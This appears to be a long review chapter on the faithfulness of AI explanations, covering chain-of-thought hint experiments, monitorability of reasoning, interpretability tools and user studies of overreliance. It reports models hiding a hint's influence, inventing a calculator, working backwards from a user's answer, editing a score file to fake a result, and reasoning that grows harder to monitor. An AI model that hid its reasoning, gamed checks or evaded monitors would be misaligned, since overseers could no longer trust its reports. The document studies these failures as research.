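Researchers can't easily check a chain of thought against everything that happens inside a model. But they can add something to a question that changes the answer, then see whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

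In an example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), researchers ask a model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly picks the Mississippian. When they ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. In one version of its reasoning, it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it writes that the Hohokam are associated with the temple mounds, which is false, and doesn't mention the professor.

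Only the hint has changed, so it very probably caused the switch. Models also switched for other reasons, but only about 1% to 5% of the time. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence, and just repeating the hint doesn't count.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, followed the hints but didn't mention them in their justifications. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was not trained to reason at length. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost no model gave the user's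 doubt as the reason.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint and found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures come from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Young also reports Anthropic's finding that models taught by further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models have used a hint in a question while writing that they saw none.

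Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times in response to the five hints that added text to the question. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its rate poorly.

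DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's study, and that his judge accepted a broader range of admissions. A rate like this therefore applies to a model on a particular test, and we can't assume it carries over to other questions.

### What counts as an admission

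Young measured admissions in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed the reasoning to a panel of three models only if it found none.

| Hint | Cases where the model switched | Admissions according to Claude | Admissions according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
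| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion, then give other reasons for the same answer without writing that the opinion mattered. The phrase search counts this as an admission, but Claude may not. The user at least knows that the opinion came up, though not how much it influenced the answer.

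Many users read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the suggested wrong answer 819 times. In those cases, 93% of its reasoning texts contained such words, but none of its answers did.

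These shares are approximate because words on Young's list, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear for other reasons, and some models might have made the same mistake without a hint. But the difference between the reasoning and the answers is large enough that someone who reads only the answers will miss most of what the reasoning reveals.

### What silence about a hint means

Suppose a hint decides a model's answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the model's explanations acknowledge this 70% of the time, which is about the average in Young's first study. Then 210 explanations acknowledge the hint's influence and 790 don't, including 90 for answers the hint decided. A reader who finds no acknowledgment can lower her estimate that the hint decided the answer from 30% to about 11%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, 925 explanations don't acknowledge the influence, including 225 for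 answers the hint decided, so her estimate would fall only to 24%.

An admission is more useful. If a model writes that it is following the professor's view, the reader knows that its answer isn't independent evidence for that view.

Outside experiments, nobody plants the hint, so the reader may not know which influences to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and some simplified hard problems with clearly illogical steps. Reasoning models did better here too, but their reasoning was still sometimes unfaithful.

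### When the model needs the written steps

The hint test may underestimate how much a chain of thought can reveal, because a model doesn't need written steps to copy a suggested answer. But an ordinary language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If a harder problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. Its text then contains part of the calculation, even if it omits other parts.

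Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps. According to Young, the effect varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and examines what the model writes next. It identifies task difficulty as one factor that determines how much the written steps matter.

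Some parts of a long chain of thought affect the answer more than others. Young cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that text after the first 70% to 85% of the chain had less and less influence on the answer, and Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found from models' internal numbers that they often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the model was undecided until the end.

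*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to try a method it would otherwise have missed, and the model might then write out exactly the steps it used. The reader wouldn't learn why the model tried that method but could still check the solution.

The opposing argument is convincing for hard mathematics or long programming tasks, where a model would usually get the answer wrong without writing out the intermediate steps. It is less convincing for a short factual question, a judgement about a job applicant or a recommendation to a patient. There, the model may be able to reach its answer without the written steps, and an influence missing from the text can affect the answer more than any step in it.

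### Whether a monitor can still read the text

Developers also read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, usually with a second model that flags suspicious passages. Monitorability is how well such monitoring detects the behaviour it targets. Young credits Von Arx and colleagues (2025) at METR with arguing that reasoning can be informative here even when it is unfaithful. For example, an agent might omit most of its calculation but still write "I'll change the test so that it passes".

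Young reports that Meek and colleagues (2025) found models can appear faithful but remain hard to monitor because their stated reasoning leaves out key factors, and that this varied sharply between model families. Korbak and colleagues (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful or harder to read. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores its responses according to what people prefer. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model to compare responses in which a model had followed a hint, such as an answer attributed to a professor. GPT-4o strongly preferred the responses that didn't mention the hint. To someone who doesn't know that the model switched its answer, one response reads as a confident argument and the other contains an odd remark about a professor. This evidence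 is indirect, since the researchers had no access to the reward models that companies actually use. Rewarding only correct answers avoids this pressure but doesn't keep the text readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

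The statement is fairly strong evidence of a decline, because OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate it. It isn't evidence that Astra misbehaves more than Sol, since Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's evaluations. The findings on monitorability also come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its steps.

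But a change in design could weaken that argument. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes a model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, models may eventually reason in steps that people can't read.

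### How a model added 36 and 59

If the text may omit what matters, researchers can try to read the calculation directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They used a technique from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They train a replacement model to imitate parts of the original with some 30 million features. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
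2. For a single prompt, they work out which features are active and how strongly each affects the others and the output. They then remove the unimportant ones to leave a diagram of the calculation.
3. They test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as predicted.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives the correct answer, 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

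The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method schools teach, but the diagram for this prompt showed the same two calculations as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and these describe people carrying the 1.

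The explanation is unfaithful to how the model reached its answer, but it does justify the answer, since anyone who follows the arithmetic can confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95. MYCIN, by contrast, could trace how it reached its conclusions but could not justify them. The model's explanation would still be a poor guide to its mistakes. A person who carries digits may forget a carry, while a model that combines an estimate with a last digit might be wrong by exactly ten.

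The model also used the same memorised sum in unexpected places. In a list of academic references, it had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It had a feature for journals founded around 1960, and it used the feature for adding 6 and 9 to predict 1995. When the researchers replaced the addition feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to do the addition, because replacing a feature that merely accompanied the addition would not have changed the year.

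### Guesses that look like calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the diagram showed that the model did compute the square root of 64. In another, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. The model's output described using a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

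In the third example, a user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently reasoned its way to the new one. In the square-root problem, it kept finding 8 as the root of 64 whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this check by asking the question again with a different suggestion.

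Another case bears more directly on whether an answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features, active by default, that lead it to reply that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar, so when asked which sport he plays, the model replied that it couldn't say. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he didn't write. Features for familiar names were active even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This suggests that recognising a name without recalling the fact could be a warning sign for a single output.

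Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from such diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and the method doesn't explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt and not another. It therefore couldn't show why the model used the user's suggested 4. The researchers also had a good idea of what they might find in these examples, but a person checking an unfamiliar answer usually won't have one.

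### Words that a model could say but doesn't

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't written. Their method, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is the Jacobian lens. At each stage of its calculation, a model has a long list of internal numbers, *h*. Using 1,000 texts, the researchers estimate how a small change in each number affects the model's final numbers, both for the current token and for later ones. The averages form a table, *J*. To read the numbers at one stage, they calculate

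lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here *W* converts the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that *h* generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging picks out what a model is disposed to produce in general, not just its next word in one text.

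Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers depended on the same pattern.

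Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens picks out the J-space. At any moment it contains only a few dozen concepts and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. To find out what the rest does, they removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

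These results suggest that a model can report some of its reasoning because it uses the same patterns to reason and to speak. They also suggest that this ability is limited, because the model does much of its work outside the J-space. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so its statement about the language was a poor guide to how it was writing.

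The lens can also reveal things that don't appear in a model's answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. When a model read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared. To use such words as warnings, a person would need to know how often they appear when nothing is wrong and how often they are missing when something is, which striking examples can't show.

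Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so people who use a commercial model through a website can't apply it themselves. Anthropic has released the code and a demonstration for models with public weights.

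### Checking a single answer

Suppose a woman asks a language model whether she can take two medicines together, and mentions that her brother thinks it's safe. The model writes some reasoning and answers yes.

If the model's reasoning cites her brother's opinion, she shouldn't count the answer as a second opinion. If it doesn't, his opinion may still have mattered, so she can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning him. A change from yes to no would suggest that he influenced the first answer, or at least that the model's answer isn't stable. If the answer is still yes, her brother probably wasn't the reason for it, but it could still be wrong.

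The reasoning may also include a claim she can check, such as that neither medicine affects how the body breaks down the other. If a pharmacist or a reliable reference confirms this, she has some evidence for the answer, even if the model reached it another way. If the claim is false, she has a reason to reject the argument, though the answer could still be right.

A specialist with access to the model might be able to trace whether it recalled something about the two medicines or worked backwards from her brother's opinion, though this would probably fail for most prompts. The specialist could also apply the Jacobian lens. In one of Anthropic's examples, the lens showed "WARNING" and "dangerous" while a model was processing a message from someone who had taken a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising it. If those words appeared while the model was producing a reassuring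 answer, she should call a pharmacist before taking anything. Their absence would not show that the combination is safe, because the model may have no information about the danger.

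## Experiments in which people see explanations of a model's predictions

In several early experiments, people who saw a model's advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did even better. The table shows three of their examples.

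| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In such experiments, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), who ran the income study, also compared explanations with confidence scores. Confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but explanations did not. Better calibrated trust still didn't make people's decisions more accurate, perhaps because people had little information about the cases beyond what the AI had.

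### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Bansal and colleagues wanted to give people a chance of improving on the AI, so they chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Paid online workers decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions like those in the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

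The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by a person. For logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style. Some groups saw an explanation only for the AI's answer, and others also saw one for its second choice.

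On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they scored 88%. In all three tasks, no type of explanation, even one written by a person, led to significantly higher scores than showing only the answer and confidence score.

The confidence score may account for most of the gain. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the beer reviews were in the half where it was less confident. If a person followed the AI on the more confident half, where it was right on 24 of 25 reviews, and judged the other half herself with 82% accuracy, she would score 89% overall, which is what participants achieved. This is only a rough check, because reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. An explanation would add something only if it helped her with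 the one confident mistake or with reviews she would misread herself.

Explanations of the AI's answer made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, an explanation that highlights the praise may lead a reader to stop before reaching the disappointment.

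Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were obvious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing the case for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit from doubting an answer, they also had to find the right one. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw this version with explanations written by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

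### A model with its whole formula on display

These results might be due to poor explanations, since LIME may misdescribe a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that avoided this problem by showing some participants the entire model. The 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results.

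Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Every participant who had a model's help saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

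Two of the twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. More surprisingly, people who saw the formula corrected these errors less than people who saw only the predictions. The researchers had not predicted which group would correct more, since someone who understands a model might notice where it fails or might believe it more.

Their later experiments suggest a different reason, that people were too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual. The note didn't explain the model. Software could produce such notes automatically, because it can recognise an unusual combination of features without knowing whether the prediction is wrong.

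These results don't refute Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because someone with time to examine a model can still find faults in its formula, as people did with the model that had learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients. But a person who has to judge one case after another may do worse when she can see the formula.

### Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. In the experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a few lines of text written by a language model. They could change their answer at each step.

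| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but didn't raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy, and it didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

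With only 27 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A second study of 100 students, with only 20 in each group, also found no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and adding a heat map, a written explanation or probabilities. But in a third study, a language model's explanations did improve answers to LSAT questions, so the result doesn't hold for every task.

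One reason explanations might raise confidence without improving accuracy is that people treat them as a sign of competence. This is reasonable in everyday life, because a colleague who can give reasons for a claim usually knows more about it than one who can't. But a program that explains every output also gives reasons for its wrong ones. Explanations can also lead people to trust a system too little. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites a study in which people shown implausible explanations underestimated an image classifier's accuracy.

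An experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows how much a feeling of understanding can differ from actual understanding. They used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word, so showing those scores faithfully explains its predictions. The program handles negation badly and labels "Wasn't good..." as positive. The 200 crowd workers studied 20 examples and then predicted how the program would label new sentences.

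Some participants saw the word scores as a heat map, some saw them as a bar chart, and others saw no scores. The heat map made the program feel more predictable than the bar chart did, although both show the same information. But neither display significantly improved people's predictions. In two other groups without explanations, the researchers added random noise to the program. People in these groups made much worse predictions, but they didn't rate the program as less predictable.

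People who trusted the program more were worse at predicting its output, but this doesn't show that trust caused their mistakes. The program was wrong on half of the 20 examples, so people who still trusted it may have been paying less attention.

Studies that measure only trust can't detect such problems. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports that average trust in a simulated loan system was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 when people could question the system about its decisions. The study had 15 participants and doesn't report whether their decisions improved. Each participant used both an accurate system and a deliberately bad one, so higher trust was not always a good thing.

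### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, people who don't want to do that work will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem.

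In a set of experiments with mazes, an AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and in some conditions an explanation helped people check the suggestion. Finding the way out of a hard maze takes a long time, but following a route already drawn is quick, and a route that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, where they saved a lot of work, but made little difference in easy ones. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid.

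The account fits several of the null results. Participants took about 17 seconds to judge a beer review, so a highlighted phrase could save them little time. The phrase also couldn't prove the label right, since the rest of the review might contradict it. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, readers had to compare the panels to check a sentence about how the shapes change from one panel to the next, and that comparison is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

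It also suggests why heat maps help so little with medical images. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray a network relied on, but a radiologist who looks there still has to make the diagnosis, whereas someone checking a route through a maze only has to follow it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces designed to make people think before the AI can influence them, a technique they call cognitive forcing. One interface required people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The cognitive forcing interfaces reduced overreliance compared with just showing the AI's answer and an explanation.

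A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer can see when the two disagree, so she knows which cases need a second look. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may never form an independent opinion to compare with it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, in which people estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model, provides some support for this. Those who saw the formula corrected the model's large errors better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

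Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't ensure that people resolve disagreements with it well. Cohen and colleagues' students also answered first, and when the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time if most confident. This was sensible only if their confidence was a good guide to whether they were right.

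The main drawback of cognitive forcing is that people dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to give lower ratings to the interfaces they performed better with. A company that chooses an interface by asking customers which one they prefer may therefore choose one that encourages overreliance. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

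### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it causes: errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system didn't flag it.

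Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested whether professionals' knowledge protects them from such errors by helping them recognise a bad explanation. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions and chest X-rays, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Clinicians' accuracy rose slightly with advice from sound models and fell considerably with advice from biased ones. Heat maps that should have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

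In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professional sleep scorers at their normal work. The scorers marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. In some sessions, an AI only suggested where arousals occurred. In others, it also gave confidence scores and showed which parts of the signals had influenced each suggestion.

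On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers' average trust in the AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their confidence in their unaided scoring at 8.4. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions.

It is harder to tell whether they scored any better, because experts often disagree about arousals. The researchers compared their scoring with two standards. One was a consensus of the scorers' own unaided marks and those of the expert who originally scored the recordings. The other was that expert's marks alone, which were part of the dataset used to develop the AI. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only when a scorer finds most of the arousals and raises few false alarms.

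| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of scorers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Original expert's marks | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Measured against the consensus, the scorers did no better with the AI. They found more of the arousals but added enough false ones to cancel out the benefit. They readily accepted new marks that the AI suggested but seldom deleted their own. Measured against the other standard, they improved a good deal. But the AI had been trained on marks like the ones in that standard, so anyone who followed its suggestions would have moved closer to the standard whether or not the standard was correct.

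Scorers' results, relative to the AI's own, were about 18% better with explanations than without, but the researchers again measured this only against the original expert's marks. Each condition also used a different patient's recording, which may explain part of the difference. Sessions with explanations took about twice as long.

One scorer trusted the AI too much. The scorer said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only about a third of its marks matched the consensus and about three-fifths matched the original expert's. With the AI's help, the scorer's false alarms rose from 156 to 236 by the consensus standard. In one session without explanations, the scorer looked only at the passages the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes, while the median for such sessions was 18. Accepting nearly every suggestion and skipping the unflagged passages risks both false alarms (errors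 of commission) and missed arousals (errors of omission).

The scorers worked both with the AI's help from the start and by scoring a recording themselves, then reviewing it with the AI. Their counts of arousals, which doctors use for diagnosis, were more accurate when they scored first, though here too the recordings differed between conditions. Six of the eight scorers still preferred help from the start, which was much quicker.

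Kraft and colleagues also review research suggesting that a clinician's experience and the format of an explanation affect how much the explanation helps. In one study, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. In another, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples, and were largely unaware that the format had affected them. Clinicians may also say they are sceptical of an AI's advice but follow it anyway, so their answers to questions about trust can understate how much they rely on it.

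### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers can warn users in advance about where a model fails, instead of explaining each output. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 adults in the UK, who looked at the results of an AI that screens photographs of skin for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, everyone saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heat map.

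The groups differed only in their introduction. One group saw no example predictions. Others saw confident predictions, uncertain predictions, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the patient's skin was the same.

Only this last introduction had a reliable effect, and it was small and inconsistent. It changed how people rated individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but it didn't change their general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Differences between the sets of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductions.

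People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since the participants never learned the true diagnoses and had little to learn from except whether the scores and the heat map seemed consistent. People who use a skin-cancer app at home often don't learn the true diagnosis either. But the participants only rated the AI, so the study can't show whether a warning would have changed what they did about a suspicious mole.

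### Why the results differ

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled many experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to performance. A more recent meta-analysis by Haag, cited by Schuff and colleagues, focused on explanations and found no significant difference in performance between types.

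Averages like these can hide explanations that work, because the experiments differ in ways that should affect the result. The most important difference seems to be how skilled the people are compared with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that people and AI tended to gain from working together when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A person who is generally worse than the AI will usually make the decision worse by overruling it, unless she can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

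Equal skill doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI will do better together than alone, either. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 cases. If they fail on the same 20, neither can correct the other, and no explanation of the AI's reasoning will supply the missing knowledge. If they fail on entirely different cases, at least one of them is right on each case, and choosing well between their answers could in principle bring the score to 100. The book review task in Bansal and colleagues' study left less room for this kind of improvement than the other tasks, because the AI was seldom right where people struggled.

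Crowd workers may also have little reason to study explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they earned five cents for each correct judgement of a review, on top of the bonuses. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people will check more when more is at stake, so such experiments may underestimate how much explanations can help someone deciding on a treatment. But the clinicians and sleep scorers were professionals, and explanations didn't reliably help them spot the AI's errors either. People working in a busy hospital may also have less time for checking than participants in an online experiment.

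The tasks are artificial in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told people the right answer after every case, which makes it easier to learn where an AI fails, but doctors may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Cohen and colleagues chose problems for their second and third studies so that the AI was wrong on 40% of them. But someone using a model that is right 95% of the time may see a long run of good outputs before the first error, and could easily have stopped checking by then.

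More experiments with professionals would settle some of these questions, but few exist. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews showing that only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods include a user study, and that about 5% test real users on their real work. This is partly because professionals are hard to recruit. Many of the sleep experts Kraft and colleagues approached declined, mostly because they feared that AI would replace them or that the study would make their expert knowledge public.

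## Experiments in which people read a language model's explanations

A heat map is meant to describe a classifier's calculation, whereas a language model's explanation is usually an argument that its answer is right. The argument may not describe how the model reached the answer, but it gives the reader claims to try to check. It also tends to sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Developers train these models to give responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

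### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people can judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now. The researchers had chosen questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

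The models' confidence, taken from their token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.746 and 0.781. The readers, who never saw those probabilities, did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.589 and 0.602. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. The explanations gave readers very little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers to doubt.

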